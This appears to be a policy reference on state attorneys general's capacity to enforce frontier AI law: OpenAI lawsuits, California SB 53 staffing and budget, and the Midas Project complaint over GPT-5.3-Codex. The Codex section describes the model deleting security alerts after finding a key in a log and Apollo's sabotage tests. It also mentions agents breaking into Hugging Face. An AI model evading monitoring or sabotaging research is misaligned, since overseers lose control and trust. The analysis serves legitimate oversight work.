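# Can State Attorneys General Check Frontier AI Companies? Staff, Expertise and Outside Help

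## What attorneys general are asked to check about frontier AI

A state attorney general (AG) is the chief legal officer of a US state. AGs advise state agencies, represent the state in court and sue on behalf of the public. Voters elect most of them, though Lama (2019), in *State Attorneys General*, counted eight appointed by a governor, one elected by a legislature and one appointed by a state supreme court. The AG is not usually the state's top police officer. Local prosecutors sit inside the AG's office only in Alaska, Delaware and Rhode Island, Lama noted, and elsewhere an AG may have little criminal jurisdiction. AGs therefore act against companies mostly through civil powers, by demanding documents, suing, and seeking penalties and court orders.

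Some AGs now also police companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and the states have filled part of the gap. The work is more technical than an ordinary consumer case. A lawyer can find out whether a used-car dealer rolled back an odometer, but even specialists may disagree about whether a developer was right to conclude that its model cannot help a criminal break into a hospital network.

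### The powers

Most of the lawsuits so far rest on consumer-protection law. Every state and the District of Columbia lets its AG sue over "unfair or deceptive" business practices, according to Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* (2026), a law-school course text. These statutes are broad enough to cover AI without mentioning it. If a company tells parents that a chatbot is safe for children and it is not, the AG can treat the claim as a false statement about a product.

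On 14 October 2026 the AGs of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI, largely on this basis. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety while its products did harm, especially to children. They also complain of "rogue" agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves), and Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI says it has built safety protections into ChatGPT for children and will continue to do so (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

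AGs also supervise charities. A charity has no shareholders to complain when its directors neglect its purpose, so the AG represents the public. *What Attorneys General Do*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, lists charitable trusts among the office's typical duties. This duty is relevant to AI mainly because a nonprofit controls OpenAI. The AGs of California and Delaware therefore had a say in the company's restructuring in October 2025, and they have an interest in the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can require safeguards or halt a model's release.

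Finally, legislatures have begun to write laws specifically for frontier developers. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires them to publish safety documents and report serious incidents, and the AG enforces its civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025). New York and Illinois also have frontier safety laws, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

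No federal AI statute in force in December 2026 displaces these state powers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the main attempts to override state AI laws: an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state obligations on AI developers over risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It would leave generally applicable law in place, and its co-author Lori Trahan is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive.

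Elections may matter sooner than Congress. Democrats gained the AG offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Iowa and Kansas are suing OpenAI, so two of the eight October cases will pass to AGs who did not file them.

### From complaint to settlement or trial

An investigation usually starts with somebody outside the office. Venable's *State Attorney General Investigations* (2025), a law firm's guide for financial companies, lists consumer complaints, whistleblower reports, press coverage and coordination with other agencies as triggers. Many complaints end in mediation between the customer and the business, or in referral to another agency. If the staff decide to investigate, they may begin with a letter asking for information. A stronger tool is the civil investigative demand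 (CID), an order that lets the AG obtain documents, written answers or sworn testimony before suing anybody. Most private litigants must file a lawsuit before they can demand such evidence.

Courts give AGs a good deal of room to investigate. NAAG's *Recent Decisions on CID Enforcement* collects several rulings from 2023. Tyson Foods failed to quash a New York subpoena about meat prices during the pandemic because it had not shown that the documents were "utterly irrelevant to any proper inquiry" or that the search was plainly futile. In a Massachusetts case, a company wrote back to refuse a civil investigative demand (CID) instead of asking a judge to set it aside, and the court held that the company had therefore lost its objection to personal jurisdiction.

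Michigan's AG wanted to investigate how the drugmaker Eli Lilly priced insulin. An appeals court stopped her office's subpoenas because Michigan's consumer law exempts conduct that another law specifically authorises, and Lilly was legally authorised to make and sell insulin. The state supreme court then agreed to hear the AG's appeal. If a federal agency ever licensed frontier models, a developer could try the same argument in any state with a similar exemption.

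Once the staff have their evidence, the AG can settle without filing anything in court, or sue. After suing, the AG can go to trial or agree to a consent judgment, which is a settlement that a judge enters as a court order. NAAG's *Consumer Protection 101* lists injunctions, civil penalties and restitution for consumers among the possible remedies. The AG can also keep gathering evidence after suing. In 2023, a Pennsylvania court let the state's AG use discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence during a lawsuit, to look for violations that the office had not known about when it sued, going back five years before the complaint.

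AGs often pool this work, and over about thirty years they have developed protocols for joint cases. The eight AGs who sued OpenAI in October coordinated more loosely and filed separately. Counting Florida's suit, nine state courts now have many of the same claims before them.

### What the companies publish

California law defines a frontier model partly by the amount of computing used to train it. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the threshold is more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, which are basic calculations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification.

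Frontier AI developers publish two kinds of document that matter to an AG. A safety framework states in advance how the developer will test a model for dangerous capabilities and decide what safeguards it needs. A system card, published with a particular model, reports that model's test results and safeguards.

Suppose a fictional developer's framework promises a cyber test before every release, and the system card for its newest model includes the sentence "Our tests found no serious cyber risk." The company is claiming that it ran tests, that they produced a certain result, and that this result justifies its conclusion. An AG might doubt any of these claims, and each is much harder to check than the one before.

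### Document check, record check, safety judgement

The categories of checking below are this reference's own, as are the rough estimates of staff and time.

In a **document check**, staff check whether the company published a required document or sent a required notice. For the invented claim, a paralegal finds the framework and the system card on the company's website and confirms that the card was published with the model and reports a cyber test. The paralegal also saves dated copies, because web pages change. A lawyer who knows the statute then reviews the result. The work takes the two of them a day or two on ordinary office computers, and the company doesn't need to cooperate. Much of SB 53 can be checked this way. The Legislature declared in its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that it meant to create more transparency and that collective safety would still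 depend in part on developers taking due care.

Developers send their incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, so the attorney general's staff may have to ask that office what it received. Outsiders can only estimate how many operations a company used to train a model. If a developer maintains that its model falls below the threshold, a paralegal cannot settle the matter from a website.

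The invented company passes its document check. Its sentence could still be false.

In a **record check**, the AG compares the company's internal records with its public statements. The AG sends a CID for the test logs, the drafts of the system card and the messages between the testers and the people who approved the release. Suppose the logs show that the model completed none of the 40 simulated break-ins it was set, as the card says. The testers may still have used a version from March, which the company trained further before releasing it in May. Or a manager may have struck out the words "moderate risk" from a tester's draft. An AG could build a deception case on facts like these without judging how dangerous the model is.

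This takes two or three lawyers, an investigator and part of a technologist's time. A technologist is a computer scientist, engineer or data specialist who works on investigations with the lawyers. The technologist matters because a lawyer may not notice that a log is missing, or that two logs refer to different versions of a model. The office needs document-review software and storage but no special chips. It should expect the work to take months, and longer if the company contests the CID in court.

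Several of the October allegations are of this type. The states accuse OpenAI of breaking a pledge to put a larger share of its computing into safety research, which an investigator can test by comparing the pledge with the company's allocation records. The states also draw on whistleblowers. Bernard and Hendrix report that the allegations about rogue agents cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into a company that hosts AI models. Admissions are very useful to an office without technical staff because they remove much of the work of proving what happened.

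A **safety judgement** is a decision on whether the company's conclusion about risk is technically sound. Suppose the invented company's records are in perfect order and show 40 honest attempts on the right model, with no successes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no success in 40 attempts is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 7%. The clean result is therefore compatible with a model that gets in about once in every 14 attempts, and a criminal who can afford hundreds of attempts would find such a model very useful.

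The calculation also favors the company because it assumes that the 40 tasks resembled real targets and that the testers gave the model the tools, time and instructions a determined attacker would.

A company's claim about "serious" risk also depends on what it means by "serious". Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises SB 53's bar for catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys property worth over $1 billion. The scenarios include cyberattacks without "meaningful human oversight". A company that adopted that bar without saying so could write "no serious cyber risk" about a model capable of shutting down a small hospital. Lawyers can judge whether this would mislead the public, but whether the model could shut down the hospital is a technical question.

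To answer the technical part, an office needs specialists in testing AI models and in breaking into computer systems, and probably a statistician, none of whom should have a stake in the company. They need access to the model, preferably without the public version's safeguards, and to the company's own test environment. Running the model repeatedly on long tasks takes a lot of computing power, most likely on the developer's servers, because a state law office does not own machines that can run a frontier model. Finishing the tests in a few weeks would be quick, and after a few months the company may well have replaced the model.

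The specialists would also have to choose a standard to judge against. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the head of a trade group, told a panel in December 2026 that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. Schruers speaks for the industry that would be audited, but the difficulty is real, and an AG's expert would face it when testifying.

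The eight states want the courts to restrict OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves unless the company can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). If a judge granted their request, somebody would have to decide whether OpenAI had met the condition, and reading the company's email would not be enough to do that.

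### Authority and capacity

An office's legal authority is what the law entitles it to demand or order, and its capacity is what its staff can do with what it gets. The AG could very likely use a CID to obtain every log from the hypothetical company's 40 break-ins, given how little relevance the New York court required in the Tyson case. But if nobody on the staff can tell a demanding test from a weak one, the office will depend on the company to explain the logs.

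Capacity cannot make up for missing authority, either. Michigan's AG lacked the authority to subpoena Eli Lilly, and hiring chemists would not have changed that.

The AGs' association, NAAG, acknowledges the shortage in general terms. On its emerging technology page, it describes innovation as "outpacing governments’ ability to fully assess" its effects and says AGs are turning to other public bodies, nonprofits and universities for expertise. AGs can also share lawyers. The eight who sued OpenAI in October have the same counsel, and large passages of their complaints are identical, which must have made the drafting cheaper. For its count about the testing of autonomous agents, Iowa may also need someone who can say what adequate testing would have looked like.

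## California: the staff and money for enforcing the frontier AI law

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, runs the state's Department of Justice and is the only official who can sue a developer for penalties under SB 53. For this work, his department asked for eight new positions and $250,000 for outside experts. The request went through the public budget process, so anyone can compare it with the department's duties under the law.

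### What developers have to do

Most duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained or started training a model above the 10²⁶-operation threshold and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Each of them must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to recognise a dangerous capability, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses a threshold, its use of outside evaluators, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

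The act sets no capability thresholds or minimum level of safety. Each company writes its own framework, and the state can penalise it for breaking that framework. A cautious company could therefore face more liability than a careless one whose framework promises little.

Developers must also publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include simple facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years, which should help an AG who starts investigating long after a release.

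Finally, SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. If a company sincerely misread its own test results, the AG would have to show that the reading was unreasonable, which a lawyer is unlikely to manage without technical help.

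An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The Legislature removed the audit requirement, as Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) point out in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Under the law as passed, a developer could apparently satisfy the reporting duty by disclosing that it used no outside evaluator for a model.

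### What the attorney general has to do

The AG can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. SB 53 lists four grounds: failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with the developer's own framework. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A company that trains a model above the threshold but earns less than $500 million still has to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but if it doesn't, the AG would have to sue under another law.

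The AG can identify a missing framework with a document check. Determining whether a company followed its framework usually takes a record check, in which the AG compares the company's promises with its logs. But if a framework promises "adequate" safeguards before release, someone must also judge whether the safeguards recorded in the logs were adequate.

The AG also receives reports from whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their company may not retaliate if they go to the AG with reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. From 1 January 2027, the AG must give the Legislature an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed. The whistleblower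 reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public may learn little beyond what the annual report contains.

Whistleblowers may be the cheapest technical help the office can get, because an engineer who worked on a test can explain what its logs mean. But the office's staff still have to assess the engineer's claims. If a tester writes to the AG that the company's cyber tests were too easy, the staff must work out whether the tester is reporting a violation or an ordinary disagreement between colleagues.

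Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with disasters and the 911 system. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The act defines four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or injury
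- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the deception incident can happen without anyone getting hurt or losing property. It is also the hardest for lay staff to recognize, because they would have to decide whether the model's behavior counted as deception and how much it added to the risk.

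Large developers also send the emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The office must limit access to these summaries to personnel with a specific need to know. It may pass incident reports to other state agencies, but the act does not require it to alert the AG. If a developer concealed an incident altogether, neither office would have a record of it, and the AG would have to learn about it from a whistleblower, a journalist or a victim.

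The Department of Technology also has a small role. Every year it must recommend whether to update the act's definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies and models the act covers.

### The budget request

In January 2026 Governor Newsom proposed eight permanent positions for the Department of Justice to carry out SB 53. According to Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 6's *Hearing Agenda* (2026), the cost would be $2,204,000 in the 2026-27 budget year and $2,137,000 a year after that. The staff would review whistleblower complaints, publish the annual report and enforce the act. The department also said it would need outside consultants with "deep technical expertise". It estimated their cost at $250,000, based on what it pays for similar consultants.

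The agenda does not divide the eight positions into lawyers and technical staff, although it gives such a breakdown for another request. The department wanted two deputy attorneys general, who are staff lawyers, and a legal secretary to enforce a new law on pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run drug coverage for health insurers. It asked for the same three posts to pursue illegal online gambling and planned to get its software expertise from consultants, according to Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 5's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) for 5 March. If the SB 53 team follows this pattern, most of the eight are lawyers and support staff.

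Without the consultants, the SB 53 request comes to about $244,000 per position, compared with $294,000 for the pharmacy team. The eight SB 53 positions may include more analysts or junior staff, or the pharmacy figure may include other expenses. The department also told legislators that it needed outsiders for the technical work, which it would have had less reason to do if it had budgeted for several senior AI specialists.

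| Request for 2026-27 | Positions | First-year cost | Paid from | Outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, Department of Justice | 8 | $2,204,000 | General Fund | $250,000 |
| AB 853 (AI content labels), Department of Justice | 4 | $1,210,000 | Unfair Competition Law Fund | no separate figure |
| AB 56 (social media warnings), Department of Justice | 2 | $595,000 | Unfair Competition Law Fund | $150,000 |
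| SB 53, Office of Emergency Services | 2 | $618,000 | General Fund | no separate figure |

The SB 53 request met no visible resistance. The Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 5's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) for 28 May proposed approving it as budgeted, and Assembly Democrats took the same position in Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 6's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan*. Both documents came before the final Budget Act, but the money very likely survived because the governor and both houses wanted the same thing. Neither document shows whether the department has found eight people to hire.

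Most of SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Cease and colleagues note, but the money for the new positions came only with the budget year that began on 1 July. The department therefore had to enforce the act without those positions for the first six months.

The AB 853 request gives some idea of what the existing staff could do. AB 853 covers provenance data, which is attached to an image, video or recording and shows where it came from and whether AI made or altered it. From 2027, large online platforms will have to detect this data when it follows a widely adopted standard. The department said it "currently lacks the legal and technical resources" to evaluate AI disclosures, detect non-compliance and investigate deceptive AI practices at the scale AB 853 requires.

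An agency that wants money has an incentive to emphasise what it lacks, and the wording about scale allows for some existing skill. Still, checking whether a platform reads a standard label is fairly simple, because an investigator can upload a labelled picture and see what happens. Judging whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon is much harder, and a department that needed four more people for the labels probably didn't have many who could do it.

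The emergency office's two positions are for setting up a channel for developers and the public to report incidents, and a confidential one for summaries of internal risk assessments. Because of late amendments, legislative staff had not included this office's costs in their analysis of the bill. Two people can run these channels, but the act also requires the office to review the incident reports developers file. For that, it may have to borrow security specialists from the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which it oversees.

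### What $250,000 of expert time can do

The agenda includes no hourly rate for the SB 53 consultants, but it does include one for experts in cases under AB 56, which requires social media platforms to warn users about mental health harms to young people. The department expected those cases to involve complex technical investigations and to need several experts in computer science and related fields. It estimated their rates at $500 to $1,000 an hour "(or greater)", for 150 to 300 hours of work a year.

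At those rates, $250,000 buys 250 to 500 hours, or about six to twelve weeks of one person's full-time work. The $250,000 appears to recur every year, because the total request falls by only $67,000 after the first year.

Checking documents would use very little of these resources. Suppose that ten companies count as large frontier developers and that each releases four models a year. If two people spend two days on each of the forty transparency reports and ten frameworks, they will need 200 working days in total, a little less than one employee's year. An expert might spend an afternoon on the occasional difficult question, such as whether an update has modified a model enough to need its own report.

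For a record check, a technologist might spend one day a week for six months, or about 200 hours, reading test logs and telling the lawyers what to ask for next. The budget would cover one such investigation at the highest rate or two at the lowest. If the company fought the case to trial, the same budget would also have to cover the expert's report and testimony.

A safety judgement could use up the whole budget. Three specialists working full time would use 250 hours in about two weeks and 500 hours in about four. The department might therefore afford one quick evaluation a year at the lowest rate, with no money left to defend it in court or pay for computing. SB 53 includes a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but those provisions take effect only if the Legislature funds them, and the cluster is meant for research and innovation.

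Staff technologists would cost less per hour than consultants. The department's work on disputes with the federal government cost an average of about $221 an hour in 2024-25. If a staff technologist cost the same, $250,000 would pay for about 1,130 hours. Consultants make sense when the office needs expertise in a narrow field, such as biological weapons, for a few weeks at a time. They are less useful at the start of an investigation, when the lawyers are deciding which logs to demand and may not yet know that they need a consultant.

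### The AI expertise program

Legislators had already considered building that knowledge inside the department. SB 69, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have required the AG to create a team responsible for AI, recruit or train technical staff, work with universities and civil rights groups, and report publicly every year. McNerney argued in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 69* (2025) that state institutions "lack the capacity and expertise to fully understand these powerful technologies". The Senate passed the bill 35 to 0, and it had no registered opposition when it reached that committee.

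The department expected to need 28 staff to implement SB 69, at a cost of $3.8 million in the first year and $7 million a year after that, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025). The department also told legislators that it could not implement the bill without new money. On 29 August 2025 the committee held the bill, which kept it from a vote of the full Assembly, and CalMatters' *SB 69* (2025) lists no later action. The committee most likely held the bill because of its cost, since two other Assembly committees had approved it unanimously. Newsom signed SB 53 one month after the committee's decision.

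The 28 staff would have worked on more than frontier models, since the department planned to spread them across its public rights, criminal law and administrative divisions. The requests for SB 53, AB 853 and AB 56 add up to 14 positions and about $4 million. The department may end up with half as many people as it wanted for SB 69, each assigned to enforce a particular statute.

Bonta went ahead with a program of his own. Cease and colleagues report that by November 2025 he had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". In February 2026, while his office was investigating xAI over sexualised images, he said in an interview that he was "beefing up" in-house expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program". Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) gives no staff numbers. The program may have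 its own staff, or it may be mostly a name for the people the department hires under SB 53 and AB 853.

If Bonta does hire the technologists, even one could read a system card on the day it came out and tell the lawyers whether it was worth the consultants' time. But without SB 69, which would have made the program a legal duty, a later AG could let it lapse.

### What else needs the staff and money

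Eight positions are a small addition to the department, about one in every 760 of the 6,093 in its proposed budget, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026). Most of the others are for work such as running databases, enforcing firearms laws, handling criminal appeals and representing state agencies.

The department spends far more time on disputes with the federal government than on AI. Between July 2024 and June 2025, its staff spent 92,212 hours on these disputes, at a cost of about $20.4 million. That is equivalent to about 51 people each working 1,800 hours a year. The eight SB 53 staff could supply about 14,400 hours a year if they all worked on nothing else. The department projected that the federal work would need $34 million in 2025-26. Newsom proposed an extra $10 million a year for it through 2028-29, more than four times the SB 53 request.

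These figures don't show that the department has taken any lawyer off an AI case to work on birthright citizenship. But the Public Rights Division, which includes the consumer protection and charitable trusts sections, handles some of the federal work, so the two kinds of case probably compete for the attention of the same senior lawyers. The federal cases are also easier to justify at budget time. The department credits them with protecting access to over $175 billion in federal funding, while a violation of SB 53 can bring in at most $1 million.

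The SB 53 positions depend on the General Fund, the state's main account. In a February 2026 discussion of firearms regulation, the Legislative Analyst's Office warned that multiyear deficits left no capacity for new ongoing commitments. The same deficits are relevant to funding eight permanent AI enforcement positions.

AB 853 and AB 56 depend instead on the Unfair Competition Law Fund, which collects penalties from consumer-protection cases and pays for new ones. In its March agenda, the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 5 put the fund's balance at $216 million at the end of 2024-25, $39 million a year later and $1.9 million at the end of 2026-27. Much of the decline comes from loans to the state's General Fund of $130 million in 2024-25 and $150 million in 2025-26, which are scheduled to be repaid around 2027-28 but have no mandatory repayment date. Until the state repays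 the loans or the department wins large penalties, the fund will have very little money for an AI labelling case that runs over budget.

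## California: the complaint about the release of GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work through long computing tasks by itself. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law by releasing the model without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) says the case could become the first test of the act. Whether it does depends on Bonta's office, because the Midas Project can't seek the penalties itself.

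The attorney general's office would have to work out what OpenAI's framework means, what the company did and what the model could do. How much it would have to measure the model's capabilities depends on which side is right about the framework's wording.

### The accusation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

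GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it passed the company's thresholds on all three sets of cyber tests. In one set, the model succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated intrusions into computer networks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached High capability but couldn't rule it out, so it applied safeguards against misuse as a precaution. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and asked people who often used the riskier functions to verify their identity.

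The Midas Project's complaint concerns safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's intentions, such as by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI's framework ties these safeguards to "large-scale internal deployment", or heavy use of the model by the company's own staff. Although the public release prompted the complaint, the alleged breach largely involves this internal use.

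### What the framework means

The disputed text is one row of a table. The column on risks describes two dangers from a model with High cyber capability. Criminals could use it to carry out more attacks, and "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", the model could get around the technical controls that OpenAI uses to contain and monitor it. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for something like a serious cyberattack without a human directing it. The next column, on safeguards, requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment and does not mention autonomy.

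The Midas Project reads the safeguards column literally and argues that the model needed the safeguards because OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI reads the two columns together. In a note in the system card, it called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a High cyber model that also has long-range autonomy, which it believes GPT-5.3-Codex lacks. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, Nolan reports.

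The Midas Project's reading is attractive because OpenAI's drafters wrote the autonomy condition into one column and left it out of the column that sets the company's obligations. But OpenAI can argue from the purpose of the misalignment safeguards, which exist to deal with a danger that the framework describes as needing both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. Elsewhere the framework lists a misalignment report as a "potential response" when a model with long-range autonomy also reaches High in some category. This provision would add nothing for cyber models if they needed the safeguards anyway, although it would still matter for models that reach High in biology.

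*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, was written when the framework was new, before the dispute. It says that the consequences of High cyber capability "probably" include misalignment safeguards, and that the role of autonomy is unclear. This gives some support to the Midas Project's reading and some to OpenAI's claim of ambiguity. The post is very critical of OpenAI in general, but the argument over Codex can't have influenced it.

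A court would ultimately decide what the wording means, and an AG's lawyers can argue the point without a computer scientist. Besides the text, the best evidence would be OpenAI's drafts from early 2025 and its instructions to the staff who had to apply the table. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. An investigator would want to know when it realized this, and whether anyone there had been preparing to meet the requirement before then. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but a safety framework isn't a contract, and judges are reluctant to impose penalties under an unclear rule.

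Even if the Midas Project is right about the table, OpenAI may have had a way to comply. An appendix to OpenAI's framework lists several claims that can justify deploying a model despite the risk of misalignment, and one or more of them can be enough. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which the appendix suggests supporting with evaluations showing that the model cannot act autonomously in the way that would be dangerous.

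Autonomy therefore matters on both readings, but what the AG must prove changes. If OpenAI is right, the AG has to prove that the model had long-range autonomy. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI needed good evidence that the model lacked it, and the AG could win by showing that this evidence was too weak, which is much easier for a law office. OpenAI would probably answer that the examples in the appendix are labeled illustrative.

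### What OpenAI did

The system card already contains much that an investigator could use. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff were using the model. It monitored this use asynchronously, reviewing the model's actions after they happened. OpenAI conceded that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough for a "Safeguards Report" on internal deployment. It also wrote that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model performs by typing commands.

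Any lawyer could find these admissions in an afternoon. They make the Midas Project's allegation plausible but don't prove it. OpenAI might have had other safeguards that are acceptable under the appendix, such as restrictions on the model's access to the internet or to company systems. The framework also doesn't define "large-scale", so OpenAI could argue that its internal use was too limited to count.

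A record check could settle most of this. The AG would send OpenAI a civil investigative demand for:

- logs showing how many employees used the model, from what date and with what permissions
- any safeguards report on misalignment, including drafts
- the autonomy test results, with the version of the model tested
- the papers and decisions of the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews launches

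OpenAI has promised in its framework to document the reports this group receives and the group's decisions and reasoning. If the company had no record of a decision on the misalignment safeguards, that would be evidence against it. The framework also lets employees request summaries of the test results and the group's recommendations, so a current or former employee might have a copy. A technologist could match the tests to the model version and explain the permissions.

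### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

OpenAI told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy on the proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

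The OpenAI system card contains evidence for both sides. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI wrote that the simulated intrusions suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one of them, the model set off too many alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to enter the alarm system and deleted the alerts. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model failed the exercise. The model was following instructions to attack, so the episode isn't evidence of bad intentions, but it does show an ability to get around monitoring, which the framework's risk column covers.

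However, the model solved none of the harder exercises that Irregular, a security lab, gave it in planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. In Irregular's other tests, it often gave up or asked for hints against instructions, and the testers had to tell it to continue. The simulated networks in OpenAI's tests also lacked the active defenders that a real company might have.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than the human experts Apollo had tested. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI makes this kind of argument about autonomy. However, Apollo gave the model short tasks and told it to commit sabotage, so the tests don't measure how far it could get alone in a real company.

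This evidence doesn't establish that the model had long-range autonomy, or justify much confidence that it lacked it. OpenAI applied the misuse safeguards because it couldn't rule out High cyber capability, but it treated the lack of evidence of autonomy as a reason not to apply the misalignment safeguards, even though it had no robust test for autonomy. That second decision is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI framework's statement that any single round of testing gives a lower bound on what a model can do. In OpenAI's defense, proxy tests and expert opinion may have been the best evidence available at the time.

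An AG would need outside testers to get an independent answer. CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, Irregular and Apollo had all worked with GPT-5.3-Codex before its release. But the AG cannot order a federal agency or a foreign government to help, and a defense lawyer or a critic of OpenAI would ask about Irregular's and Apollo's relationships with the company. The testers would also need the February version of the model. A civil investigative demand might not cover the model itself, so the AG's office might need OpenAI's consent or a court order to run it.

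Cost would also be a problem. Before the launch, red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) spent 3,526 hours on one part of OpenAI's misuse safeguards. That is seven to fourteen times as many hours as California's $250,000 for outside experts would buy in a year. A test of autonomy might take far fewer hours. But even after a good test, the experts could accept every result and still disagree about whether the model was autonomous enough, because OpenAI had set no threshold for long-range autonomy.

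### How OpenAI can change its own standard

SB 53 lets a developer amend its framework, but the developer must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The AG cannot veto a change. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and leadership decides whether to adopt it.

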